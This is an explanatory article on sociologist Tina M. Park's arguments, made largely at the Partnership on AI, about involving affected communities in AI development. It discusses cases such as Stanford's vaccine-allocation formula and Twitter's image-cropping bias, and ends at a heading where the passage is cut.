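# Tina M. Park on who gets a voice in responsible AI

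## Tina M. Park's work and the practices she responds to

Tina M. Park is a sociologist who studies how AI systems affect workers, communities of color and other socially marginalized communities, meaning groups whose experience differs from the majority's because of structured inequality. From 2020 until at least early 2025 she worked at the Partnership on AI (PAI), a San Francisco non-profit whose members include several of the largest technology companies. Since May 2026 she has been executive director of Upturn, an American research and advocacy group concerned with technology and civil rights.

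Park writes about public engagement, which means involving people from outside a development team in decisions about an AI system. In her earlier texts she mostly calls it "stakeholder engagement". It is part of what the industry calls responsible AI, the effort to build and use these systems with attention to the harm they can do. Park argues that the people an AI system affects should share in decisions about it, and that a company can collect a lot of their input without letting them share in those decisions.

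### Training and career

Park studied cities and race before she worked on AI. Her early staff biography at the Partnership on AI lists a degree in political science from the University of California, Los Angeles, a master's in urban planning from New York University and a doctorate in sociology from Brown. Before the doctorate, she researched how the Great Recession affected housing prices and consulted on real estate development. As a sociologist, she examined the research designs and theories that sociologists use to study race, and she helped lead a pilot study of undocumented medical and law students in the United States.

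Partnership on AI (PAI) took Park on in 2020 as a research fellow for a new project, Methods for Inclusion. By March 2023 she was its head of inclusive research and design, a role that PAI's *Welcoming New Team Members and Roles at PAI* describes as promoting equitable practice throughout the organization, in its partnerships as well as its research.

Park left Partnership on AI (PAI) sometime between April 2025 and April 2026. PAI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025), published in April 2025, lists her as lead author under her PAI title. When Upturn (2026) announced her appointment on 17 April 2026, it described the PAI job as past. In between, a contributor's page at Tech Policy Press lists her as an independent researcher, and a staff page at DAIR, the Distributed AI Research Institute, lists her as a research associate. At DAIR she contributed to the Luddite Lab Resource Hub, which DAIR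 describes as a resource for unions and organizers fighting AI and automation at work. According to Upturn, she also advised REAL ML and did qualitative research with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, on how the insurance industry affects AI.

In the Upturn announcement, which dates from after her time at PAI, Park says she wants to see that "powerful interests are held accountable for the harm that digital technologies inflict". Her change of workplace is substantive, since DAIR and Upturn press companies from the outside, while PAI includes them in its discussions. Nothing in the announcement suggests that she changed her mind about public engagement, and the texts that set out her case all date from her years at PAI.

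### An organization with companies inside it

The Partnership on AI (PAI) brings together technology companies, universities and civil society groups to develop guidance on the social effects of AI. It had nearly 100 partner organizations in early 2021. The partners listed in its *Annual Report 2025* include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the free-expression group Article 19 and Upturn.

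Companies also pay for much of this. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft supported the organization at the start, and every for-profit partner contributes annually. Several rules are meant to keep that money from influencing the work. PAI treats its primary corporate funding as general support, which donors cannot tie to a program. Its bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit representatives on the board. Directors approve the overall research strategy but do not decide individual projects' conclusions.

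The arrangement gave Park access that an outside critic would struggle to get. The task force behind the 2025 Guidance had 18 members besides PAI's own staff, including employees of IBM, Google, Apple, Intel and eBay. Google Research also hosted online sessions where its staff commented on the draft. Park discloses in the acknowledgements of *Guidance for Inclusive AI* that PAI funded the initiative and Google gave travel support for a related workshop.

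Jerremy Holland, director of AI research at Apple, sat on the task force, and the 2025 annual report lists him as chair of PAI's board. He was one of 18 members, and there is no sign that he skewed the result. Still, a director's help with drafting fits poorly with the rule that directors stay out of the substance of projects.

A second constraint is that companies decide whether to follow PAI's guidance, so guidance that goes beyond what they will consider is likely to go unused. Park (2025) openly accepts this in *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for ‘More Inclusive’ AI*, writing that advice on engagement has to allow for the commercial pressure to reach the market first, or nobody will be able to carry it out.

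Park also knew the case against multi-stakeholder initiatives, which bring companies and their critics into one organization, as her employer, PAI, does. In her essay "Paving an Intentional Path Towards Inclusion in AI Development," she warns that participation can legitimize the status quo. One of the two works she cites for this point is *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a 2020 report on such initiatives by the group MSI Integrity. The essay appeared in *AI Principles to Practice* by Ema, Gal and colleagues (2021), a collection introducing international work on AI ethics to readers in Japan. Park did not apply the criticism to PAI by name.

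### Users, and the people whom user research misses

Technology companies consulted outsiders long before people spoke of responsible AI. Participatory design, which involves a technology's future users in its design, dates from the 1970s and relies on interviews, focus groups, surveys and evaluations of working systems. User experience (UX) research is the form most companies know today. UX researchers study how people use and respond to a product, for instance by giving trusted users a test version or by asking potential customers what they want from the next one. Park considers such collaboration essential to a successful product.

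Park's concern is whom UX research reaches, because it starts from the user, and for many AI systems the user is an institution. Her 2022 white paper, *Making AI Inclusive*, gives the example of an algorithm that helped set grades in 2020 for A-levels, the exams English pupils take at the end of secondary school. The algorithm's user was Ofqual, England's exam regulator. The students were what Park calls "impacted non-users", people affected by a system they neither operate nor buy.

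A UX team could have studied Ofqual's staff carefully, found the system clear and convenient, and never spoken to a student. The same could happen wherever an organization uses software to make decisions about other people, as when a landlord screens tenants or an employer sorts job applications. The people being decided about have the most at stake, but they aren't the customers, so a company that wants to hear from them has to seek them out.

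### Diverse Voices in Seattle

In 2019, the year before Park arrived, PAI's ABOUT ML project was drafting recommendations on documentation for machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn patterns from data. Such documentation records how developers built a system and what data they used, so that others can check it. Researchers whose papers the project built on urged PAI to stop consulting only the "usual suspects" and to learn directly from communities affected by the technology.

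PAI turned for help to one of its partners, the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, which had developed a method called Diverse Voices in 2015. The method relies on "experiential experts", people who know a subject from life or work rather than from formal training in the technology. Tech Policy Lab's guide to the method, *Diverse Voices* (2017), sets out the steps. The organizers take a draft policy document and identify the under-represented groups it affects. They assemble a panel for each group, show it the draft, and condense its comments into feedback for the document's authors.

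In an earlier trial, a panel on disability reviewed a draft white paper on augmented reality, technology that lays digital information over a person's view of the world. The draft defined the technology as an addition to the senses, and the panel pointed out that for a blind person it might replace one. The distinction matters in law, because a rule that switched the devices off in restrooms to protect privacy would inconvenience most people but deprive a blind person of the means of finding the way. The authors changed their definition.

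The Lab's consultants convened three panels in Seattle to review the first draft of ABOUT ML. Partnership on AI's *Appendix B* reproduces the invitation to one of them, a panel of people who buy IT systems for their organizations. The organizers asked panelists to read the draft for one or two hours, attend a two-hour meeting, and then spend another hour or two on a revised version that incorporated their comments. Panelists did not need to be technologists. They were asked to look for weaknesses and omissions and to bring stories to illustrate their points. This panel met at the university's law school on 15 November. The ABOUT ML team received the panel's comments after a service had transcribed the discussion and the comments had been summarized.

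In *Methods for Inclusion*, the post that announced Park's fellowship, Park and Yang (2020) credit the exercise with two benefits, though they give no examples. They say it brought up potential harms, obstacles to use and further uses that the drafters had not considered, and drew on the expertise of groups that technology development usually leaves out.

One of the panel's recommendations does survive in the later version of the document. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* contains colored boxes, called Quick Guides, that explain technical ideas in less academic language, and PAI says it added them because the panel recommended them. The boxes are useful for lay readers, but they affect how the document explains itself and are not evidence that the panels changed what developers should record.

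Each member of the procurement panel received $200 for four to six hours of work, or roughly $33 to $50 an hour. The Tech Policy Lab describes the method as low-cost, which is true for panelists and authors, but facilitators do most of the work because they recruit the panels and analyze the transcripts. The method's developers estimate about 40 hours per facilitator for each panel and recommend two facilitators and at least three panels, so reviewing one document would take them about 240 hours in total. This is a general estimate, not a record of the hours spent in Seattle. Park and Yang call the method potentially "resource and time-intensive" for companies that might want to consult people repeatedly. They add that it does not suit every stage of a project. Because it starts with a finished draft, it is of little use to a team still deciding what to build.

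Park and Yang's more serious reservation is about power. The Diverse Voices team paid its panelists and took their expertise seriously, but its method could not guarantee that the findings would be used. Park and Yang say plainly that this was not for lack of trying. The facilitators gave the findings to the people in charge of the project, who could use or ignore them, and the procedure gave panelists no vote or other way to insist on changes.

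With ABOUT ML, the panels' input could be lost at a further step. The panels were reviewing recommendations about documentation, and PAI offered the results for its partners to try out in their own organizations. So PAI's drafters had to accept a comment made in Seattle, and then a company's developers had to act on it, before it could affect any product. Comments can get past the first step. Besides the Quick Guides, Tech Policy Lab's *10 Years of Impact* (2025) credits Diverse Voices with two additions to Washington State's revised Access to Justice principles, one on preserving human contact and one on access in different languages. Both are changes to a text, which cost little to make, whereas redesigning or delaying a product costs a company more.

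Methods for Inclusion grew out of this experience. Park was to look for practices that AI developers could adapt from fields where people had argued about participation for decades, including public health, education, community organizing and urban planning, her own former field. She was also to identify the obstacles facing developers and the communities they might approach, and to write case studies of real attempts at participation.

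The study that followed drew on nearly 70 interviews with AI practitioners and researchers, including data scientists and UX researchers. More than a third of them worked outside the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada, an unusually wide geographic spread for research on this industry. Advocates for social equity and for diversity and inclusion gave supplemental interviews. This balance matters for reading her later work because the study offers better evidence of what people inside AI development find difficult than of what it is like for the people they invite to take part.

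### Main texts and talks

- 19 November 2020: Park and Yang announce the Methods for Inclusion project and explain what PAI learned from Diverse Voices.
- April 2021: Park's essay in the collection by Ema and colleagues develops the argument of that post under her name alone.
- 20 July 2022: Park's *Making AI Inclusive*, a white paper she wrote alone, offers four principles and three recommendations for ethical engagement.
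- 27 March 2023: Park and Christine Custis, then PAI's director of programs and research, hold an online discussion, *Turning Inclusive Research and Design into Practice and Developing AI Responsibly*.
- Autumn 2024: at CSCW, an academic conference on computer-supported cooperative work, Park and other task force members run the workshop *Practicing Inclusivity in AI*, where participants apply the draft Guidance.
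- February 2025: Park takes part in the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium in Paris, known as PAIRS, whose program includes a session on the draft.
- 27 February 2025: Park publishes her reflections on the symposium and the Paris AI Action Summit in Tech Policy Press.
- April 2025: PAI releases the *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, advice for companies on public engagement, which Park wrote as lead author with contributions from the task force.

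## Why affected people should share in decisions, and how participation can harm them

Park, in *Paving an Intentional Path Towards Inclusion in AI Development*, gives three reasons for involving more people in AI development. The first is commercial. A PlayStation controller suits most players, but someone without full use of both hands is unlikely to play games that require it, so an adapted controller or spoken commands would bring in new customers. The second is that designing for people at the margins can produce something better for everyone, as with curb cuts, the small ramps where sidewalks meet the street. American wheelchair users and other disabled activists campaigned for them, but people with strollers, heavy carts and wheeled suitcases wanted them too. The third, which Park considers the most important, is preventing harm. AI systems have already hurt disadvantaged groups, and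 developers who involve members of those groups may avoid hurting them further.

A company can act on the commercial reason without sharing any decisions, since it can learn what buyers want from market research. The curb cut comes closer to Park's conclusion because disabled people pressed for the change themselves, but their demand happened to suit nearly everybody. Interests often conflict. For example, a tenant-screening tool that gives applicants more chances to contest a refusal may take more of the landlord's time. In such cases only the argument from harm still applies. The argument is that people who live with a system's consequences notice things its developers miss, and that they have a stake in choices developers would otherwise make for them.

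### Stanford's vaccine list

Park opens the 2021 essay with a case from December 2020, when Stanford Medicine used an algorithm to decide which staff would get the first COVID-19 vaccines. She uses it to illustrate harm and the loss of public trust, not to prove that participation works, but it is still a useful test of her argument.

According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020), the vaccine formula gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48, based on factors such as age and the prevalence of COVID-19. It favored staff over 65 or under 25 and gave too little weight to exposure at work. Seven of the first 5,000 doses went to front-line residents and fellows. These doctors in training rotate between units and treat COVID-19 patients, yet some senior doctors working from home qualified ahead of them. In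 ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*, Sarah Johnson, a third-year resident, complains that colleagues who had been joining by video from home got the vaccine first.

The residents had knowledge that was missing from the formula. One of them, Angela Primbas, told the Daily that the administrators had left residents, senior doctors and even department chairs out of the decision. But the hospital could have found the error without sharing the decision. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, report that the tool used no machine learning and only followed rules that people had written. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, told them that Stanford could have emailed staff for their job, age and level of training, run the formula and seen the result immediately. Under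 the broad definition Park adopted in 2022, answering that email would count as participation, even though it would have given nobody a say in the formula.

A trial run could not have settled what the formula should aim to do. A hospital trying to prevent deaths will favor older staff, while one trying to prevent infections will favor those who care for patients directly. Niraj Sehgal, Stanford Health Care's chief medical officer, acknowledged that either weighting would push some group down the list. Park's case for shared decisions is stronger here than for the error itself, because choosing the aim means choosing between people's interests.

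The residents got a say by protesting. More than 200 residents and fellows demonstrated on 18 December, and within days chief residents were meeting administrators, the hospital had a new allocation method, and over 600 residents and fellows had received their first dose. The hospital also promised them representation on its committees. But they were doctors with their own council and the attention of the press, which most people ranked by an algorithm don't have.

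### Twitter's cropping tool

Park relies more directly on the example of Twitter. In 2018 the company began cropping photos with a machine-learning model trained on eye-tracking data. The model scored every region of a picture by how likely people were to look at it, and the software centered the crop on the highest-scoring point. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes the bias test the company ran before launch. The company put two faces from different demographic groups in one image and checked which face got the highest score, repeating this 200 times for each pair of groups. It found no racial or gender bias.

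Two years after the launch, users posted examples in which the software chose white faces over Black ones. Park concludes that neither the bias test nor Twitter's efforts to diversify its workforce had been enough, and that it took a broad base of users to expose the problem.

The company's second analysis mostly supports her on race. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports a 4% difference from equal treatment in favor of white people over Black people, with a wider gap among women (7%) than among men (2%). Users had also posted cases of the software choosing men over women, but overall it favored women by 8%. Individual examples helped the company decide where to look, but they were a poor guide to the size of a bias or even its direction.

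Users also complained that the software cropped women's photos to their bodies. Twitter examined 100 pictures of men and 100 of women and saw no sign of the problem. About three crops in each group missed the head. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane then ran the model on 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events for *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*. In 138 of them (41%), the crop landed on the body as users had described, usually because the model had picked out a background logo or a fashion accessory. They chose photos likely to show the fault, so 41% is not an estimate for women's photos in general. The complaint was still sound, though many users' fear that the model had learned to focus on women's bodies was probably wrong.

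Park notes that several women who research AI had already reported such crops in 2019. She cites a post by one of them, Anima Anandkumar, who recalled men in the field accusing her of inventing the issue. Twitter had input by then, but it came from people whom others in the field were ready to dismiss.

The best evidence for Park's view is Twitter users' complaint that they had no control over how their own pictures appeared, a problem no bias test could have measured. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) did the second analysis for the company, in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, and took their research questions from users' concerns. They concluded that fairness metrics alone could not capture the harm, and they recommended dropping this kind of automatic crop. Twitter began showing standard-sized photos in full. The complaints led its engineers, who had been asking whether the software cropped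 people equally, to ask whether software should crop photos at all.

This doesn't show that consulting users before launch would have caught the problem, since a small panel might never have uploaded a red-carpet photo. The users' discovery also wasn't inclusion in Park's sense, because nobody invited or paid them, and Twitter alone decided how to respond.

### Why a headcount measures the wrong thing

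In 2020, Park and Yang distinguished participation from inclusion. They use "participation" to mean involving other people, without specifying who, for how long or for what purpose. The only value behind it is a belief that more input makes a better product. Inclusion is participation that aims to make people part of a group, with the power to help make its decisions.

Companies that want to show participation tend to count participants. Suppose a firm collects 5,000 survey responses about a tenant-screening tool. It can't tell from that total who never received the survey, who had no time to answer it, or whether any answer changed the tool. If the firm instead gave five tenants the power to delay the tool's release, its count would be lower, but those tenants would be far better included. Park and Yang add that organizers of participation tend to assume anyone who wants to join can do so,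 whereas inclusion starts with identifying what keeps people out.

A count broken down by race or gender would be only a partial improvement. In the 2021 essay, Park points out that a diverse group can still exclude its less powerful members if the others undervalue their contributions, as Anandkumar's experience suggests.

The definition leaves open how much power is enough. Park wants outsiders to become, ideally, one of many decision-makers. A single community representative on a board of twenty would meet that description and could lose every vote. Her distinction is useful for identifying companies that only collect opinions, but less useful for judging those that share a little authority.

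### If all participation is labor

In the 2022 white paper, Park widens the meaning of participation to cover any direct or indirect contribution to an AI system. She reasons that AI systems need a great deal of data and the public supplies much of it, so the systems' value depends on the public. Her first principle is therefore that all participation is labor, and developers should recognize it as such by asking people for consent, letting them opt out and offering compensation to those who agree. People should also be free to withdraw from a system they come to find harmful.

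Park credits the consent rule to Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They argue that machine learning already relies on unacknowledged participation. ImageNet, a collection of millions of images researchers have used to train and test image recognition, depended on hundreds of thousands of photographers and on online workers paid per task to label the pictures. People also contribute when they carry a phone running Google Maps, or when they prove they are human by picking out photos for a website's security check.

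The principle is easy to apply to people who join a panel or label pictures, but harder to apply to people whose data a company merely collected. A developer who scraped a photo years ago cannot ask for consent in advance. Deleting the photo from the dataset does not remove what a trained model has already learned from it. One picture among millions would also earn its owner almost nothing. Park allows for some of this by saying that suitable recognition depends on how passive a contribution was, its purpose and the expertise it took. She also wants companies to decide how to pay and credit passive contributors, whether to share profits with them, and whether people can take their data back, but she leaves the answers to each project.

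"Labor" is also probably the wrong word for being recorded. In the published version of *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) defend the wide definition by arguing that machine learning gets its power from intimate, fine-grained data, which creates responsibilities toward the people concerned. That is a good argument for having duties to them, but not necessarily an employer's duties. For example, a tenant whose payment history is used in a screening tool needs to be able to see and correct the record, and a fee of a few cents would not help them do that.

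Payment can even make matters worse. Sloane and colleagues describe Google sending contractors into the streets to collect selfies and signed consent forms from members of minority groups in exchange for small rewards. They observe that people in such projects are often "relatively powerless to refuse" the money and often receive partial or deceptive information. Such a project could satisfy the consent rule on paper, so Park needs a second principle, about power.

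### Reasonable mistrust

The second principle is that engagement must address inequalities of power, some of which come from the company's position. Members of the public can rarely see proprietary information or influence major decisions. They depend on developers for this access, and the developers may not have the authority to grant it.

Other inequalities predate the company. Park writes that Black Americans know well how others have profited from their bodies and labor. She cites a study of African Americans' views on research and the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which US government doctors left Black men untreated for decades. People who have that history in mind have good reason to hesitate before sharing their data or advice.

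Participants with a respectful, well-prepared facilitator still have no access to the company's plans and no recourse if it ignores them. Park adds that racism and misogyny are likely to affect the relationship even when the people involved treat each other as equals, and that parity on one dimension, such as gender, doesn't remove inequalities on others. She asks for policies that reduce these inequalities, and for a shift from building for people to building with them.

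Park's view of trust has changed somewhat. In 2020 and 2021 she presented lasting, trusting relationships as a benefit of inclusion. By February 2025 she was asking for arrangements that do not require "unearned trust" from the start, with open decision-making and ways for the public to hold decision-makers to their commitments. Partnership on AI goes a little further in the values statement of the 2025 Guidance, a project she led for PAI's staff. It accepts that mistrust can produce useful discussion as long as everyone stays involved, and it advises companies to work with their harshest critics. Park still sees trust as a goal, and in Partnership on AI's announcement of the Guidance she called building it "a necessary investment". But she now expects companies to make themselves accountable before people have any reason to trust them.

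### How taking part can do harm

Park calls it "participant washing" when a company exaggerates minimal engagement to look more inclusive than it is. In the white paper, she warns that outsiders will probably see even a sincere team's engagement as participant washing if neither the community nor the staff who speak for it can affect the product.

For Sloane and colleagues, who warned of "participation-washing" two years earlier, participation can do harm even if nobody advertises it, because it can supply approval or free ideas to those who already hold power. They point to international development, where agencies have manufactured local people's consent to their projects, and to urban planning, where consultation has often legitimized unjust plans. Park cites their paper in 2021 for the point that participation can extract labor without proper pay or credit, and in 2025 she writes that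 some engagement has exploited marginalized communities' intellectual labor.

Participants may also find that their contribution was not used. Park recognizes that this can happen without bad faith, since people from different communities often want incompatible things and organizers have to choose. The Guidance therefore recommends that companies tell participants what the company learned from them and what it will not use. This doesn't give participants more power, but it lets them judge whether to take part again.

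A subtler danger is that people may feel pressured to support whatever the company proposes or to keep their criticism to themselves. Park's principles are in tension here, because someone struggling with rent deserves the stipend but also has the most reason not to offend the people paying it. In the Guidance, PAI suggests consulting experts on how coercion arises in a particular group and assessing the engagement's risks before recruiting anyone.

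The last of these harms is exhaustion. Companies tend to return to the same few people and organizations, who give up time they need for work and family. Some have to describe their poverty or an assault to one team after another. PAI recommends that developers read the existing research and deal with known harms before asking anybody to relive them.

Park's 2025 essay draws on history to argue that these dangers exist, but it does not measure how common they are. Her own interviews cannot show this either, because they were mainly with practitioners. The mechanisms are plausible, and the older record in development and planning supports some of them, but it is unknown how often AI companies' consultations leave participants worse off.

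Park and Sloane's group disagree about what a company can achieve. Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as short-term consultation and as justice, which means long partnerships that address the causes of harm. They write that in a corporate setting it "appears impossible" to design machine-learning products that are truly just, because companies build these systems under an extractive and oppressive capitalist logic. They tie that extraction to scale, since a business wants to sell one product in many places without the cost rising in proportion, while good participation is specific to one place and has to start again in the next. Park agrees that context matters, noting in 2021 that technology from Japan may end up in Nairobi or Brazil, but she offers no way around the expense of consulting people in each place.

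Park and Sloane's group disagree less than the word "impossible" suggests. Sloane and colleagues still recommend fair pay, consultation designed for its setting, and budgets for continuing partnerships. Park says in the white paper that most practitioners have modest aims, such as reaching more users and avoiding obvious bias, and are not trying to emancipate anyone. She thinks those aims are worth improving. Sloane's group worries more that companies will use the language of justice to describe them.

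### What engagement cannot fix

Park states in the 2025 essay that participation is not intrinsically good. It can empower or harm people, depending on how organizers treat them, whether the balance of power shifts, and what the process produces. Participation also cannot redeem a harmful product. Her example is AI for warfare, and the Guidance adds tools for making pornographic deepfakes and for constant surveillance. Asking people to help design something that will be used against them uses their insight to hurt them more effectively.

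This limit is hard for a company to apply to itself. Some products are obviously harmful, but a developer may learn that others are dangerous only by talking to the people they endanger. For such cases, the Guidance tells companies to have a procedure for reconsidering or withdrawing from a project if participants identify clear and direct harms, though the company still decides whether the harm is clear enough.

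Park's other limit on participation is meant for people who don't take part. Under the Guidance, nobody should have to participate to protect their rights or well-being, and companies should not treat public engagement as their only safeguard. Both of her 2021 cases look worse by this standard, because Stanford's residents had to protest to get vaccines their work entitled them to, and Twitter's users had to do the company's testing. People without the time or standing to do the same would have continued to be harmed.

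The Guidance also describes an ideal in which affected communities work directly with developers and have the authority to reject harmful technologies. It sets this ideal aside for now, because handing over that much authority takes resources and a commitment from the whole organization. The Partnership on AI (PAI) accepts that this "may not be an option" for many companies. PAI's stated aim, on the page introducing the Guidance, is to reduce harm within the limits of company-led engagement.

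Park accepts less than a right of rejection because companies are building these systems now, mostly without the people concerned. Her 2025 essay describes large technology companies as having great freedom to decide how AI develops and who gets a hearing, while neither regulation nor the market gives them consistent reasons to answer to the public. Civil society groups, unions and consumers already have to deal with these companies directly. Holding out for a right of rejection would leave affected people with the poor access they have today, so she prefers steady steps, even if some are mistakes.

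This choice is defensible, but much of what a company could do under the Guidance would be participation and would fall short of inclusion as she and Yang defined it. As a safeguard, she says organizers should work out beforehand how much participants can change, tell them, and look for places to give up more control. This honesty prevents participant washing, which depends on exaggeration, but a company can be honest and still give people no power to stop it.

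## Barriers inside companies and the changes Park asks for

Most of what Park reports about companies comes from the nearly 70 interviews behind her 2022 white paper. PAI put out an open call for people who believed they already used participatory methods, and engineers, UX researchers and change management consultants replied. These people have run into the obstacles themselves, but they can't show how common participation is or what colleagues who never tried it think. Those who believe in the practice may also be quick to blame management when it fails.

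The interviews' wide geographic spread is a strength. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies and found only nine with participants from Asia.

In the white paper, Park described the full study, "Towards An Inclusive AI", as forthcoming. PAI's web version drops that word but gives no link or citation, and the study does not seem to have been published separately. Readers therefore have her conclusions without the interview questions or a count of how many people met each obstacle, which makes evidence from other researchers more important. Park writes that a majority of interviewees traced their interest to a personal commitment to social equity, and that "some" were frustrated by the time they spent persuading managers.

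### Why willing staff get stuck

According to Park, employees' personal commitment made a difference only where the company backed it with resources, which for-profit companies often didn't. Without a budget, employees have to improvise ways of getting feedback from outside the team while also arguing that the feedback is worth having. The work also depends on those employees staying in the job.

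Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) found much the same at commercial AI labs in *Going public*. Between September 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts. They call participation in these companies "atomised", meaning that nobody is clearly responsible for it and staff turn to it when a particular design problem comes up. One interviewee said that burnout kept people from finding colleagues who had done similar work. Most interviewees could more easily name participatory methods they had heard of than ones they had used, and the researchers concluded that the labs probably use few such methods.

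The sample is small and again consists largely of people with an interest in the subject, and three of the 12 did not allow quotation. The interviews are also less independent of Park than they look, because Groves later helped organize the task force's workshop, *Practicing Inclusivity in AI*, and Partnership on AI lists Peppin as an external reviewer of the 2025 Guidance. But these interviews ended more than two years before the Guidance came out, so the two sets of interviews are still separate evidence.

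The next barrier Park found is that companies commonly leave participation until the end of development and hand it to UX researchers. These researchers are better trained than most colleagues to think about whom a system affects, but they may not know how the model works or have the authority to change it. For example, if rental applicants object that a screening tool counts old eviction filings against them, a UX researcher can get them a clearer explanation of their score, but removing the filings would mean rebuilding a model that the company considers finished.

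*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) offers the best evidence on this point, from a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten of them. The researchers recruited 99 of the survey respondents through a paid research panel, without requiring an interest in stakeholder participation. The most common ways of involving outsiders were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which usually happen after a company has chosen a system's purpose and main features. Only 9% said UX researchers helped decide whom to involve and how much, compared with 44% for developers and 35% each for top executives and the legal team. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with its users or the other people it would affect.

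Kallina and colleagues also found that 32% of respondents said their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Practitioners who expected an effect on a group were not significantly more likely to involve it, though with only roughly 14 respondents involving non-users, the test could have missed a modest difference. Still, the size of the gap suggests that knowing about an effect is not enough to make practitioners involve the people affected.

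Release deadlines make these barriers worse. People outside the industry need time to take in unfamiliar information and reply, and a team that waits for them delays everyone else. Partnership on AI warns in the Guidance that the resulting friction discourages teams and their leaders from trying to involve outsiders. Deng and colleagues describe responsible AI staff working to schedules and budgets set by product teams, which often leave time for only a superficial check. More than 120 of their 161 studies report that companies give such work a lower priority than other AI development. Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 practitioners about users with disabilities for *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* and also found friction over which problems to fix first.

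Secrecy is another barrier. Outsiders can give little useful feedback on a product they haven't seen, but a company that shows it to them risks leaks and bad publicity, even if they sign non-disclosure agreements. Deng and colleagues found leaders reluctant to expose experimental features without a clear procedure for handling the risk. Secrecy also affects what companies learn from each other. One interviewee in Groves and colleagues' study suggested that publishing the details of a participatory method could give away intellectual property.

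One uncomfortable barrier, which the Guidance mentions only in parentheses, is that companies can benefit from not knowing about harms. Partnership on AI observes that once engagement reveals a serious harm, a company has to address it, whereas a company that never asked could release the product with "plausible deniability". Consulting people may therefore delay a release and leave a record that the team knew about the problem.

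PAI doesn't say how often companies reason this way, and few managers would admit to it. The interviews offer some indirect support. One of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees identified significant risks to a vulnerable group, but found that management would do "a bit" when bad press threatened the company's numbers. Someone at a large company told Groves and colleagues that they had been instructed to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. These are only two people's accounts, but seven of Kallina's ten interviewees said that what outsiders told them could conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues.

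### Principles and recommendations

Two of Park's four principles address these barriers. The third principle is that companies can include people at every stage of development. In the fullest form of inclusion, a community has a long relationship with the developers and can direct a project's purpose. Park concedes that most practitioners, especially those working on commercial products, are unlikely to go that far. She asks them to at least notice when they are not gathering input and to deal with the problems that may follow.

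Her fourth principle is that a company must make inclusion part of how it applies its other commitments, such as transparency, privacy and fairness. Full documentation of a model can leave affected people no better off if only engineers can understand it, or if readers have no way to hold the developer accountable for harm. Park expects developers to share enough language with experts in social inequality to work with them, but not to become experts themselves.

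Park then makes three recommendations and notes a limitation of each. The first is that companies allocate time and resources by creating explicit roles for community relationships, hiring from fields such as anthropology and disability studies, and planning work cycles that leave time to collect and use people's input. She cautions that extra money and staff may change little if the team cannot act on that input. Where community members don't take part in decisions, the employees who deal with them need the authority to act in their interests.

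The second recommendation is to plan for inclusion before development begins. A team should work out who is affected but seldom consulted, when to involve them, how to pay them and how they could hold the company accountable. Park notes that small organizations may lack the resources for this and that colleagues may ignore the plan unless they have an incentive to follow it. In 2022 she also saw no ready-made guidelines for teams to adopt.

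Her third recommendation is to train all staff in responsible AI, including the different forms participation can take. Optional training won't reach people who don't want it, so she asks senior leaders to treat training as central to the organization's success. She also wants free and paid courses for the many practitioners who work independently and don't get company training.

Part of the first recommendation has since happened. Deng and colleagues report that, since 2023, companies have created more specialized responsible AI roles and practitioners have increasingly involved users in testing and auditing. But users are still mostly involved indirectly, through staff such as UX researchers, and usually only after the core features are final. Companies have added responsible AI staff faster than they have given them authority, as Park anticipated. Training and planning also do not remove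 the reward for not knowing.

### Five areas of decision

The 2025 Guidance supplies some of the ready-made help that Park found lacking. In it, Partnership on AI divides the planning of public engagement into five areas:

- Incentives and risks: why the company wants input, who sets the goals, and what participants stand to gain or lose.
- Key actors: whom to invite, who chooses them, and what knowledge they need.
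- Organizational capacity: whether staff have the time, money and permission to do the work, including paying for interpreters, travel and childcare.
- The relationship: how much participants can decide, how they consent or withdraw, and when the company involves them.
- The overall process: who analyzes the input, what the company discloses, and whether participants can correct its account of what they said.

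Some of the questions under these headings are central to Park's argument. Partnership on AI asks whether participants can "exercise veto power over a product", so that the company could not build or release it without their consent. It also asks whether the company would let them "own" the data from the engagement, whether they could take part without a formal NDA, and whose interests the structure of the relationship ultimately protects.

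PAI leaves the answers to the company, but its description of a sponsor, the team or organization seeking the input, suggests what they are likely to be. Sponsors can end an engagement whenever they like, and they keep control of the results "to use as they see fit". A company could answer no to the questions about vetoes, data and NDAs and still complete the exercise. The questions are still useful, because a manager who has to write down "no veto" will find it harder to tell participants that they are partners.

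Partnership on AI offers an online tool for teams with some experience. The user first picks one of three types of model. Specialized narrow-purpose models do one well-defined job, such as detecting fraud. Advanced narrow- and general-purpose models include chatbots and systems that generate realistic images or speech. Customized pretrained models are general systems adapted to a particular task, such as customer service. The user then picks one of five purposes: market study, data collection and enrichment, risk and failure assessment, user testing, or oversight of a product already in use.

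Each of the 15 combinations leads to a page that lists common challenges and recommended practices under the five areas. PAI calls the tool an aid to brainstorming, which is fair. Much of the advice is repeated word for word across pages, and the introduction to risk assessment for general-purpose models includes a sentence about unshared "financial gains" that seems to have been copied by mistake from the page on data collection.

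### Testing a chatbot with renters

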